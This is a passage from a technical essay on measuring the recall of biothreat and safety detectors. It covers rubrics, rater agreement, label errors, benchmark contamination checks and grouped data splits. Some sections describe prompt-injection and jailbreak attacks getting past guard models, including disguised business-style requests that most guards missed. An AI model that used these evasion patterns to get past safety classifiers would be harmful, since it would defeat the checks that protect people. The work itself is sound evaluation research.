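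O'Brien and colleagues have indirect evidence that the filter removed much of the relevant text. They tested models on a version of WMDP-Bio in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the list of options. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the model trained on blocklist-filtered text scored 24.4%, about the same as guessing. But the filtered model still scored 35.4% on multiple-choice questions that are hard to answer by elimination, compared with 43.0% for the unfiltered model. These results support the filter as a safeguard, but they aren't enough to calculate its recall.

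### Labels from a model at Anthropic

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers for removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They had no labelled documents and used ones that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for the purpose. A "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to comply with requests, wrote the harmful documents by answering WMDP questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general test of knowledge. Each document's label depended only on which test its question came from.

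The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, working from a written description of harmful content. It had an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, had 0.94. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An F1 score doesn't determine recall. An F1 of 0.96 is compatible with any recall from 92.3% to 100%, and an F1 of 0.94 with any recall from 88.7% to 100%.

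Both scores may also be too high. The two classes came from different sets of questions and partly from different versions of the model, so a classifier could score well by detecting differences in style. The harmful label may also be wrong, since a correct answer to a proxy question isn't necessarily dangerous.

The ranking of the classifiers did not hold for real documents. When Chen and colleagues added the top-scoring classifier as a second step after the small one, filtering slightly raised the trained model's WMDP score instead of lowering it. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. Used alone at the chosen threshold, the small classifier reduced WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing gives 25%), with no significant loss on the harmless tests.

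Chen and colleagues also read samples of flagged documents and found that they matched what the filter was supposed to remove. This checks precision, but checking recall requires reading documents that the classifier let through.

### A rubric and two independent labels

A benchmark builder who wants labels for individual items needs a written rubric first. The ratings in SciHazard suggest that the rubric's wording greatly affects how well raters agree. Three raters scored each answer for executability (how complete and workable its instructions were), net-new risk (how hard the information would be to find elsewhere) and overall harm. Li and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of raters and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.811 for executability and 0.768 for net-new risk, but only 0.568 for overall harm.

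Li and colleagues attribute the gap to experts weighing feasibility and severity differently when they have to combine them in a single score. That is plausible, but the rubric probably contributed too, because it described every level of the two narrower scales but defined at least one level of overall harm only as "Minor harm". Under either explanation, the builder should ask raters specific questions and decide in advance how to combine the answers into a label.

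The rubric also needs a rule for unclear items. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test of systems that detect mental health crises, instructs annotators to withhold a label when the information is incomplete, unless there are clear indicators. In a biothreat benchmark, the same rule would move ambiguous threats into the benign class, where missing them would no longer lower recall.

Two experts should then label each item without seeing each other's answers or the detector's output. *AgentTriage* (2026), a study of security failures in AI agents, followed this procedure for 126 cases. Its annotators saw neither the system's predictions nor the expected outcomes, and a third annotator settled the 17.5% of cases where the first two disagreed on any point.

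*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, had two annotators label the same 500 prompts, and they agreed on 91.0–94.4% of decisions. Single annotators then labelled the other 10,254, which saved 47.7% of the work of labelling every prompt twice. For a biothreat benchmark, a better way to save work is to label all the threats and near-boundary items twice, and to repeat the labelling for only a sample of the plainly harmless ones. Threats are usually the smaller class, and only their labels enter the recall calculation directly.

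### Measuring agreement

Raw percentages exaggerate agreement, because two people who label at random will still agree on some items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two experts label the same 100 documents, with these invented results:

| | Expert B: threat | Expert B: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: threat | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Expert A: benign | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

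The experts agree on 85 documents. Expert A labels 40% of them as threats and expert B 35%. If both chose at random at those rates, they would agree on a threat 14% of the time (0.40 × 0.35) and on a benign label 39% of the time (0.60 × 0.65), or 53% altogether. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.68.

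On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 indicate "substantial" agreement and higher values "almost perfect" agreement. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) uses this scale with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It also reports kappa separately for each source of prompts, which is useful because experts may agree easily on prompts from one source and hardly at all on those from another.

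Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one class is rare. In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on bias in news articles, two annotators looked for appeals to popularity in 50 articles. One found them in three articles and the other in four. They agreed on 45 of the 50, yet kappa was only 0.23, because they would be expected to agree on 87% by chance. Kappa is more informative than raw agreement here because the counts imply that both annotators flagged the same article only once. A recall benchmark should therefore publish the two-by-two table along with kappa, so that readers can see how often the experts agreed on threats.

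High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), seven language models classified 1,097 descriptions of laboratory tests, and every pair had a kappa above 0.9. Kappa would be just as high if the models shared a misunderstanding. Experts who trained together or discussed the items beforehand can also agree on wrong labels for this reason.

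The main biology benchmarks don't report how often their experts agreed. Marshall and colleagues required consensus approval for every BioTIER prompt, and Wintermute and colleagues relied on internal peer review. Neither group gives an agreement statistic for its labels. The agreement figure of about 96% in the BioTIER paper is for three language models that graded responses. O'Brien and colleagues report no agreement for the labels they inherited, and Chen and colleagues had no raters whose agreement they could measure.

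Consensus is a reasonable way to get clean labels, but reviewers reach it partly by rewriting or dropping the items they dispute. A detector will meet such items in real use, so its recall on a consensus set is likely to be somewhat higher than its recall in practice. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that judgements near the risk threshold are subjective and that edge cases may remain. Readers could judge how contested the boundary was from the number of drafts that reviewers rejected or moved to another risk set.

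*CyberDualEval* (2026), which covers dual-use cybersecurity, does publish such details. Pairs of annotators gave exactly the same rating in 52.5% of comparisons and were within one level of each other in 86.8%. For ordered levels, a weighted kappa gives partial credit when two ratings are close. On the same ratings, it was 0.651 with quadratic weights and 0.521 with linear weights, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the builder states which weights were used. If the levels later become a yes-or-no label, the builder should recalculate kappa at the chosen cut, because two experts one level apart can fall on opposite sides of it.

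### Disputed and uncertain items

When two experts disagree, a third can decide, ideally after reading both sets of reasons. The choice of items to review also affects which errors are found. *CRADLE Bench* sent 131 of its 600 test items to a board-certified psychologist because the human labels differed from the outputs of GPT and Claude models. This finds careless errors efficiently, but it misses any item on which the annotators and the models made the same mistake. It also can only move labels towards the models' answers, which would favour a detector built on one of those models. Also reviewing a random sample of undisputed items would make it possible to estimate how many errors remain among them.

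An "uncertain" label is better than a forced choice for items that stay unclear after review. Researchers often drop such items from their agreement statistics. *CyberDualEval* treated 24 uncertain ratings out of 1,290 as missing. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* calculated kappa on the 2,488 of 3,133 prompts for which all five judges returned a valid label. If the excluded items were harder than average, the published agreement is too high.

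Recall also depends on how uncertain items are counted. Suppose the invented benchmark from the first section, with its 200 threats and 800 benign items, also had 20 uncertain items, and the detector flagged 186 of the threats and 8 of the uncertain items. Recall is 93.0% if the uncertain items are excluded and 88.2% if they count as threats. If they count as benign, recall stays at 93.0% but the false-alarm rate rises from 2.0% to 2.9%. Reporting all three results takes one extra line in a table.

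### How wrong labels change recall

Even a careful procedure leaves some wrong labels. Let e be the share of labelled threats that are really benign, R the detector's true recall and f its false-alarm rate. Among the labelled threats, a share of 1 − e are real, and the detector flags R of those. The remaining share e are benign, and the detector flags f of those. So

observed recall = (1 − e) × R + e × f.

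If 10% of the items labelled as threats are actually benign, a detector with a true recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2% will have a measured recall of 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 2% = 85.7%. Even a perfect detector would score only 90%.

Wrong labels lower measured recall less for a detector that flags too much. On the same benchmark, a second detector with a true recall of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 40% would show a recall of 86.8%, slightly more than the first detector, although its true recall is lower and its false-alarm rate is higher.

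The formula assumes that the detector flags mislabelled items as often as other benign items. Mislabelled items are probably harder to classify, since an expert took them for threats. If the first detector flagged half of them, its observed recall would be 90.5%. The right value for f is therefore the false-alarm rate on benign items near the boundary, if the benchmark has enough of them to measure it.

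The opposite error, labeling a real threat as benign, removes the item from the recall calculation. Measured recall doesn't change if these threats are as easy to detect as the rest, but it is too high if they are harder to detect. The error has a more noticeable effect on the false-alarm rate. If 1% of the items labeled benign are really threats, a detector with an actual false-alarm rate of 2% and a recall of 95% will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 2.9%.

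Disagreement between two experts doesn't give e directly. In the invented table, expert B rejected 10 of the 40 documents that expert A labelled as threats. If at least one expert is right about every document, the error rate among A's threat labels could be anything from 0% to 25%. If a third expert sides with B on 4 of the 10, the rate is 10%, provided that the 30 threats on which A and B agreed are real.

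For a finished benchmark, the builder can estimate e by asking new experts to relabel a random sample of the threats without seeing the original labels. Solving the formula for R then gives a corrected recall:

R = (observed recall − e × f) / (1 − e).

The sample has to be fairly large. If the new experts find that 6 of 100 sampled items labeled as threats are benign, the estimate of e is 6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.8% to 12.5%. For a detector with an observed recall of 85.7% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the corrected recall is 91%, with a range of 88% to 98% from the uncertainty in e alone.

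Experts can find label errors with less work by checking the detector's misses. In the example with 10% wrong labels, a benchmark of 1,000 labelled threats would have 143 misses, of which 98 would be mislabelled benign items and 45 would be real threats. Removing those 98 would bring the measured recall to 95.0%, almost exactly the true value. Experts who know they are looking at misses may wrongly judge the difficult ones to be benign. The builder can prevent this by mixing in threats that the detector flagged, without revealing which are which.

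## Checking for duplicated and paraphrased items

A detector that trained on a benchmark prompt labelled "threat" can flag that prompt by recognising the wording. That doesn't show it would flag a threat it hadn't seen before, so overlap between training data and benchmark makes recall look too high. If a share s of the benchmark's threats also appeared in the training data,

observed recall = s × (recall on seen threats) + (1 − s) × (recall on new threats).

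Suppose a detector flags 70% of new threats and 99% of those it trained on. If a fifth of the benchmark's threats also appear in its training data, its measured recall is 75.8%. Overlap between the benchmark's benign items and the training data similarly lowers the measured false-alarm rate.

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) checked whether the attacks used to test their prompt guard overlapped with its training data. The guard flagged all but 4 of 4,417 Russian prompt-injection attacks (prompts that try to override a system's instructions), but at least 27.1% of those attacks overlapped. Dropping them would hardly change the result, because about 3,220 attacks would remain with at most 4 misses. However, recall was only 88% on English translations of the same attacks. This may be because the guard was trained on paraphrases of the remaining Russian attacks that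 the audit missed, or because it is better at Russian, which made up most of its training data.

### The search, step by step

The search starts with a list of everything the detector learned from, including labelled prompts, synthetic examples, the data used to set its threshold and the pretraining data of any language model it is built on. Sometimes the list alone reveals a problem. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier that was meant to be tested on the public benchmark PL-Guard, but an audit of its sources showed that PL-Guard's test items had already been used to train it. PL-Guard's careful manual labels had made it attractive for both training and testing. Expert-labelled biothreat prompts are much scarcer, so the temptation to use them twice is probably stronger.

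Overlap can also be indirect. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, mentions both web pages that quote benchmark items and synthetic data built from benchmark problems. The harmful documents that Chen and colleagues generated by answering WMDP questions are an example of such synthetic data. A classifier trained on those documents has learned from WMDP even if none of the questions appear in its training data.

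The next step is to normalise the text, so that trivial differences don't hide a match. *CalibForge* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates practice tasks for AI agents working at a command line, converts text to lower case, removes boilerplate, and replaces web addresses, file paths and numbers with placeholders. For biothreat prompts, a second pass that also replaces each organism's name with a placeholder would make sense, because it would reveal prompts written from the same template.

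Exact matching then finds items whose normalised text is identical. It is fast and rarely wrong, but changing a single word defeats it.

Matching long word sequences (n-grams) catches copies with small edits and items quoted inside longer documents. Short sequences produce false matches on stock phrases, while long ones miss short prompts, since a 12-word prompt can't contain a 14-word match. *K2-Horizon* uses sequences of 8 tokens (words or parts of words) for questions instead of its tool's default of 5. *Olmo 3* (2025), another report on open language models, saves computation by checking sequences at regular intervals and extending any match in both directions.

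*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compared a guard's training data with two agent-safety benchmarks using word sequences of seven different lengths and found no shared sequences of 10 or 13 words. This is good evidence against verbatim copying, but paraphrased benchmark items in the training data would give the same result.

Jaccard similarity measures how much two texts share overall. Each text is treated as a set of short overlapping word sequences, called shingles. For sets A and B,

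J(A, B) = (number of shingles in both) / (number of shingles in either).

Take two harmless questions:

- How long should bread dough rest before it goes in the oven?
- How long should pizza dough rest before it goes in the oven?

Each question has 12 words and therefore 8 five-word shingles. The first four shingles in each contain "bread" or "pizza", so they differ, and the other four are the same. Together the questions have 12 distinct shingles, 4 of them shared, so J = 4/12 = 0.33. Changing one word lowered the similarity from 1 to 0.33, which is why sensible cut-offs can look low. The question "What resting time does a loaf need prior to baking?" means almost the same as the first question, but the similarity between them is 0.

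Jaccard similarity also fails when a short item is quoted in a long document. A 1,000-word web page that quotes the bread question in full has up to 996 shingles, so J is about 0.008. A better measure here is the share of the item's shingles that appear in the document, which is 100% in this example.

Finding paraphrases and translations requires searching by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists by the angle between them, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. This search can find the loaf question, but it also tends to match texts that only share a topic. A dangerous prompt and a harmless one about the same pathogen may well score as near-duplicates.

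A person or a language model has to judge the candidate pairs. The judge needs a written definition of a match, just as expert labelers need a rubric. A model judge may refuse to read the material, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with most of the toxin records in *BioFirewall*, so the tester should send refused pairs to a human instead of counting them as non-matches.

### Settings and yields in recent pipelines

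Meng and colleagues checked their candidate tasks against three benchmarks for coding and command-line agents. They removed any task whose instructions shared a 14-word sequence with a benchmark instruction. They then calculated Jaccard similarity over five-word shingles, with a cut-off of 0.30 for instructions and 0.45 for test code. They combined this measure with other evidence, such as shared output paths. The higher cut-off for code seems reasonable because unrelated test programs often contain the same routine lines.

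NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses a language model as judge. The team compared post-training data with 30 benchmarks by shared sequences of 8 and 13 words and by embedding similarity between overlapping chunks of text. For each benchmark question, the pipeline shortlisted the closest training samples and sent pairs with an embedding similarity of at least 0.75 or a word overlap of at least 0.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, which labelled each pair and rated its severity from 0 to 4. The team removed samples that received a contaminating label and a severity of 3 or more.

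This removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data. Those samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, 6.0% of the total, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. About a quarter of the questions in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, had a match. For a recall benchmark, the figure to report is the share of threats with a match, because a very small part of a large training set can cover much of a small benchmark.

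To measure how many copies the judge misses, the NVIDIA team altered questions from two benchmarks in 13 ways, including paraphrase, translation and cropping. The judge recognised 87.5% of the altered questions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, with one false match among 12,763 unrelated questions. Word overlap alone found about a quarter of them, and embeddings about half. Heavily cropped or generalised questions were the hardest to recognise, though some had arguably changed too much to count as copies. In real use, the judge also misses any copy the earlier steps don't shortlist.

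Both pipelines clean training data for general-purpose models or agents, not biothreat detectors, so their cut-offs may not suit short prompts about a few dozen pathogens. The language of the text also matters. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on multilingual models, lists one multilingual source that lost 17.41% of its examples to decontamination and attributes most of the removals to false matches.

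### How reliable the matching is

In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) tested eight removal rules on 16 collections of mathematics problems and six benchmarks. Two reviewers independently labelled 594 pairs of training and benchmark problems without seeing the similarity scores. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, and a third pass settled the rest. Xin used 448 pairs to choose a cut-off and tested it on the other 146, which came from different collections and different benchmark questions.

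Before anyone labelled a pair, Xin fixed five possible cosine cut-offs: 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. Xin would choose the lowest cut-off at which at least 90% of the flagged pairs in the first group were real matches, counting every uncertain pair as an error. If none qualified, Xin would report the failure and keep the 90% target. None qualified, and the best cut-off, 0.90, reached 21.2%.

| Rule | Precision, uncertain pairs as errors: first group | Precision, uncertain pairs as errors: held-out group | Share of known matches found: held-out group |
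|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 100% | 7.0% |
| Exact or word overlap | 17.6% | 65.6% | 30.1% |
| The above, or cosine ≥ 0.80 | 5.0% | 15.8% | 99.1% |
| The above, or cosine ≥ 0.90 | 21.2% | 65.0% | 87.8% |
| The above, or cosine ≥ 0.98 | 20.8% | 65.6% | 30.1% |
| Language-model judge for unclear pairs | 81.2% | 94.5% | 98.2% |

The judge gave the best balance, but it met the 90% target only on the held-out pairs. In a separate review of 80 training problems, the 0.80 cut-off removed 59, of which 52 were definitely false matches. The judge-based rule removed six, with no confirmed errors and one unresolved case. This result is encouraging, but six removals are too few to rule out a fairly high error rate.

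These results may understate the precision of embeddings, because every cosine rule also removed whatever the word-overlap rule matched. At a cut-off of 0.98, all the false matches came from the word-overlap rule. Embeddings alone might therefore have been precise enough at that cut-off, although they would have found at most about a third of the known matches. All the recall figures leave out matches that the initial search never proposed.

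The main obstacle to applying these results to biothreat detectors is the definition of a match. Xin counted a match as false if the two problems shared a template but had different numbers, because their answers differ. In a biothreat benchmark, replacing one dangerous organism with another usually leaves the label unchanged, so training on one version can help a detector flag the other. Some of the removals Xin calls false would therefore be real overlap for a detector. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* uses a definition closer to what a detector needs, since its judge counts a shared solution method as contamination even if the numbers differ.

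False matches also do more harm when the tester removes items from the benchmark instead of the training data. The 0.80 cut-off removed 16,067 training problems, less than 1% of Xin's collection. Dropping 50 of BioTIER's 398 threat prompts would remove 13% of them, and perhaps most of a small theme. *Baszta* discarded benchmarks with near-total overlap and dropped the matched rows from those with partial overlap. For a small benchmark, I would keep the matched threats and report recall separately for matched and unmatched ones, so that readers can see the difference without the tester discarding items over uncertain matches.

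### Lower scores on new prompts

A detector that does much worse on new prompts than on published ones may have trained on the published ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell the most, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that contamination may be the cause but says the study can't prove it.

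Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because the two sets contain different proportions of threats. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts are benign, compared with about 500 of the 1,300 public ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through would score much better on the public set. Young also reports each guard's overall accuracy on threats and on benign prompts, which is enough to estimate recall. The ranges below allow for any result on the 10 benign new prompts.

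| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Implied recall, public | Implied recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26.2 points of accuracy, but its recall hardly changed, so nearly all of that fall came from the different mix of prompts. Qwen3Guard's fall is real, at 53 to 62 points of recall. (These figures are approximate, partly because Young's counts by source add up to 100 more benign prompts than the stated total.)

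The new prompts also differed in kind from many public ones, which ask openly for something harmful. The new ones often present the request as business or research, such as a supposed vendor asking how to get access to a company's database. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favour styles of attack expected to succeed. Across all the guards, 87.3% of the business-style attacks got through. A guard could easily miss these attacks even if it had never seen a public benchmark, and some experts might not label them as threats from the text alone.

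The kind of prompt also affects error rates, even among public prompts. The guards made errors on about 55–57% of prompts in two jailbreak collections, compared with 9–28% in the categories of JailbreakBench. All of these prompts were available to developers, so availability alone doesn't explain the difference.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's recall stayed about the same on the new prompts, which seems to count against the idea that they were simply harder. But the guard also flagged about a third of benign prompts, so it may not have been distinguishing threats well enough for harder prompts to make much difference. The study shows that some guards miss far more disguised threats than their public scores suggest, but not how much of the gap comes from contamination.

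A better test would reword the published prompts while keeping their meaning, length and difficulty the same. If the suspect detector's recall falls on the reworded prompts, it may have relied on the original wording. The tester should also run a detector known not to have trained on the benchmark, to check whether the rewording made the prompts harder. If the suspect detector's recall falls by 25 points and the control's by 5, added difficulty does not explain about 20 points of the drop. Those 20 points could still come from a general sensitivity to wording, so they do not prove contamination.

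Developers can measure the effect more directly because they control training. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) describes experiments with pairs of language models trained on the same number of examples, where only one model in each pair saw benchmark questions. Applied to a detector, this design would show how much a given amount of overlap raises recall. Deleting the matched examples and retraining is less informative because it also shrinks the training set. *MegaScience* (2025), a paper on science training data, reports lower scores after such deletions for three of four datasets. For one of the three, the average fell only from 58.57 to 58.33, which might be due to the smaller training set.

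### When the training data are secret

Many developers don't publish their training data, so an outside tester can't search it for matches with test items and has to rely on other evidence. *FanarGuard* (2025), a report on an Arabic moderation filter, notes that the training data is unpublished for MD-Judge, a safety classifier introduced together with its own benchmark.

Items written after the detector's training cut-off can't have been in its training data, provided the cut-off date is correct and the detector hasn't changed since. Hosted filters can change without notice, as the difference between Gemini's May and July results on BioTIER suggests, so the tester needs a version number or a fresh run with new items. New items can still resemble the training data, because an expert may write them from an old paper or template that the developer also used. Items with different text but a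 common source therefore need a separate check. *SDEval* (2025), a safety benchmark for models that handle images and text, belongs to a line of work that changes test items over time. This makes memorised items less useful, but each new set needs a check that its difficulty hasn't changed.

A detector can't be trained on private test items, such as the BioTIER prompts that SecureBio withholds, as long as they stay private. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 requests and 156 responses before development and ran their guard on them only once, after it was final. But an outside tester who sends private items to a hosted detector reveals them to its operator. A contract can forbid keeping the items, but the tester usually can't verify deletion and should treat the set as less private after every run. Private items also aren't necessarily independent, for the same reason that late items aren't.

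A claim that test items are unseen also needs evidence. *GuardNet* (2026), a study of prompt-attack detectors, describes the 200 prompts of JBB-Behaviors as unseen by all the classifiers it compared. Those prompts come from JailbreakBench, which Young counts among the public sets that may have leaked into training data. Both could be right, because they tested different detectors and an item may be new to some detectors but not others.

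Marker strings, often called canaries, are unique random strings that a benchmark's owner puts in every file so that developers can find and exclude any document that contains them. If a language model can complete the string, it was almost certainly trained on the file or a copy. The method works less well for detectors, because someone who copies only the prompts leaves the marker behind, and a detector that returns a score can't reproduce a string. A possible substitute is to include a few odd, harmless prompts labeled "threat". If a detector flags them but not similar prompts, it was probably trained on the file. If it doesn't flag them, it may still have been trained on a cleaned copy.

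Some tests check the trained model for traces of a benchmark. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* mentions one such method, CoDeC, as a complement to searching the training data. Other tests measure whether a language model assigns unusually high probability to a benchmark's exact wording. These methods generally need more access than a single score from a closed detector, and a negative result doesn't show that the training data were free of benchmark items. A tester who has only scores can compare those of each original item and its paraphrases, but the result is as ambiguous as it is for any other change of wording.

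Finally, a developer can sign a statement of sources. It should list every dataset and its date, who wrote the synthetic examples and from what, the matching methods, the cut-offs and the number of matches in each class. It can cover the whole training history, which no outside test can, and it makes someone responsible for errors. But it is only as accurate as the developer's records. Before their audit, *Baszta*'s developers could have signed a false statement, in good faith, that they hadn't trained on PL-Guard.

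The benchmark's owner can make the statement easier to check by sending the developer hashes (scrambled codes) of word sequences from the private items. The developer hashes the training data the same way and reports the number of matches, so neither side shares its text. The owner can include sequences from well-known public texts to test whether the search works. This method can't detect paraphrases, and a developer could work out short or common sequences by guessing, so longer ones are safer to share.

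## Keeping shared sources and related sequences apart

A detector's training data and a benchmark can be closely related even if they share no text. Two prompts may be about findings from the same paper, and two proteins with separate database entries may descend from the same ancestral toxin. The two datasets can also share an author, a prompt template or a taxonomy. For example, if a developer wrote new training prompts for each of the 117 attack tasks behind B3, the training data would cover every task in the benchmark without containing any of its prompts.

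If a benchmark shares sources or related sequences with the training data, its recall is a fair estimate for threats that are linked to the training data in the same way. It is probably too high for other threats, and a search for copied or paraphrased text won't show by how much.

### One collection behind a filter and its tests

O'Brien and colleagues tested the *Deep Ignorance* filter partly with WMDP-Bio questions, but the filter's vocabulary came from the same papers behind those questions. The near-chance score after blocklist filtering shows that the filter removed much of what the questions cover. It is weaker evidence that the filter would remove equally sensitive knowledge from other papers.

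The blocklist flagged 8.42% of all pretraining documents, so the filter is probably not tuned very narrowly to those papers. But a broad filter can still have gaps, and questions from the same collection are unlikely to reveal them.

O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions from paper abstracts, to test whether a filtered model could use sensitive information in its prompt. The questions suit that purpose, but the abstracts came from the Forget set too. A low score on these questions without the abstracts would therefore not independently confirm that the filter works.

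The shared source makes the result of another experiment more convincing. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on the Forget papers, for up to 10,000 steps, to see whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. These papers were some of the most useful text available for answering the questions, but the filtered models still resisted this training better than models with other safeguards did.

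A separate problem would arise if the filter's own test set contained a lecture rewritten from a paper in the training split, because the classifier could recognise the paper's content. Keeping each paper and its three rewritten versions in the same split prevents this. The classifier's recall is then a reasonable estimate for other papers in the collection, but the filter and the WMDP-Bio questions still share their sources.

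The most direct remedy is a set of questions that other experts write from other papers. An option that takes less work is to hold out one of WMDP-Bio's six topics, such as viral vector research. A developer could build the filter without any papers on that topic and then measure its recall on them. Someone would first have to sort the papers by topic and keep papers that cover two topics out of training.

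O'Brien and colleagues did separate topics when they tested whether filtered models still knew ordinary biology. They used high-school and college questions from MMLU and left out its virology questions, which overlap with WMDP-Bio.

### BioSafe-Guard and its benchmark

BioSafe-Guard, the guard in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, flagged 624 of 631 toxin-design prompts (98.9%). Its developers trained it on 300 other toxin-design prompts and 300 benign ones. The training data and the benchmark have no prompts or underlying proteins in common, but all the proteins came from UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot, a public, manually reviewed database.

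The two sets of prompts probably share a template as well. In the guard's model card, *BioSafe-Guard*, quanshu01 writes that the training prompts came from one template and that other phrasings fall outside the training data. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* describes the benchmark as built mainly on a single English template. Neither source states that the templates are the same, but the paper calls the 98.9% an "in-distribution" result.

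The guard's scores also support this. During development, the guard was repeatedly trained on four-fifths of the 600 training prompts and tested on the rest. Its average recall was 98.7%, almost the same as on the benchmark, so the benchmark was no harder for the guard than a random sample of its own training data.

It is less clear whether the training and test proteins are related. The developers used CD-HIT, a program that groups similar sequences, to remove near-duplicates from the benchmark at a threshold of 50% identity (the share of aligned positions at which two proteins have the same amino acid). The account of the guard's training mentions no such comparison between training and test proteins. Swiss-Prot has 7,904 entries annotated as toxins, so a protein that CD-HIT dropped from the benchmark as a near-duplicate could be in the training data.

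The guard receives a description of the organism, the protein family and the biological target, but no sequence. Two scorpion toxins with only 40% sequence identity can have almost the same description and so produce almost the same prompt. For a prompt guard, the tester should therefore compare descriptions as well as sequences.

To measure how much the template matters, the developers had a language model rewrite 50 benchmark prompts in four ways. They also tested BERT-base, a general language model trained on the same 600 prompts but without BioSafe-Guard's earlier training on biomedical text.

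| Prompts | BioSafe-Guard recall | BERT-base recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording (all 631) | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Posed as a student's request for advice | 96% | 98% |
| Technical terms replaced by near-synonyms | 96% | 96% |
| Presented as medical research | 92% | 82% |
| Toxin, organism and target words removed | 80% | 54% |

On the original benchmark, the two detectors look equally good. With the telling words removed, BioSafe-Guard flags 40 of 50 prompts and BERT-base flags only 27. This large difference probably didn't show up on the original benchmark because its prompts were so close to the training data.

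The reworded prompts no longer follow the guard's template, but they are about the same proteins as before, which may still be related to toxins the guard trained on. The paper also reports no false-alarm rate for benign prompts reworded in the same ways. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether the guard recognizes the disguised requests or flags any protein-design prompt with unusual wording.

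The developers also tested the guard on 90 invented conversations, built from only three templates, that spread requests over several turns. The guard had flagged 97.8% of them by the third turn. In one template, it flagged 3.3% of conversations at the first turn and all of them by the third. These results are weak evidence of how well the guard would catch requests spread out in other ways.

BioSafe-Guard's 98.9% therefore supports only the claim that the guard recognises requests for toxins it hasn't seen when those requests come from the same database as its training prompts and have much the same form. For reworded requests, 80–96% is a better guide. Nobody has published its recall on toxin families that are absent from its training data.

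Its developers could measure that by retraining. Training on six of the benchmark's seven functional categories of toxins and testing on the seventh may not be enough, because two of the categories are for toxins with incomplete annotations. Those two hold 157 of the 631 prompts, and some of their toxins may well belong in the category left out. The developers would need to group the proteins by family first, or leave those two categories out of training.

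### Grouped splitting, step by step

Grouped splitting keeps related items together in either the training set or the test set. A random split assigns each item separately, so it often puts one item in the training set and a related item in the test set.

1. Choose which relations count, such as a shared paper, a shared template or a protein identity above some cut-off.
2. Compare all the items, threats and benign alike, and link every related pair.
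3. Put items that are linked, directly or through other items, into one cluster.
4. Assign each whole cluster to the training data, the test or the calibration split (labelled items set aside for adjusting scores or choosing a threshold). Start with the largest clusters, which are the hardest to place, and keep the mix of threats and benign items similar on each side.
5. Search again for related pairs on opposite sides, and move or drop any that remain.
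6. Report the number of clusters on each side and the size of the largest, along with the number of items.

The third step matters because relations form chains. If prompts A and B share a template, and B and C draw on the same paper, all three belong in one cluster, even though A and C have nothing in common. If A and B went into training and C into the test, the detector would already have learned from C's paper through B.

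Chains can also make a split impossible. If a shared database counts as a relation, all the toxin prompts behind BioSafe-Guard form a single cluster, leaving none for the other side of the split. Testing the guard on a new source would require writing prompts from a different database.

The number of clusters shows how varied the threats behind a recall figure are. A test with 300 threats in 12 clusters covers only 12 kinds of threat, and a detector that fails on one large cluster can lose a lot of recall. Confidence intervals should also account for the clustering.

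An outside tester usually can't change what a finished detector was trained on. If the developer shares the training data or runs the comparison, though, the first three steps can still be applied to the training data and the benchmark together. Any benchmark item that shares a cluster with a training item counts as affected, and the tester reports recall separately for affected and unaffected threats.

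### SafeBench-Seq

*SafeBench-Seq* (Khan, 2025) compared a grouped split with a random one for sequence screening. The dataset has 427 protein toxins and 427 benign proteins. Khan left out viral proteins and removed exact duplicates. Khan also chose benign proteins similar in length to the toxins, so that a detector couldn't tell the two apart by length.

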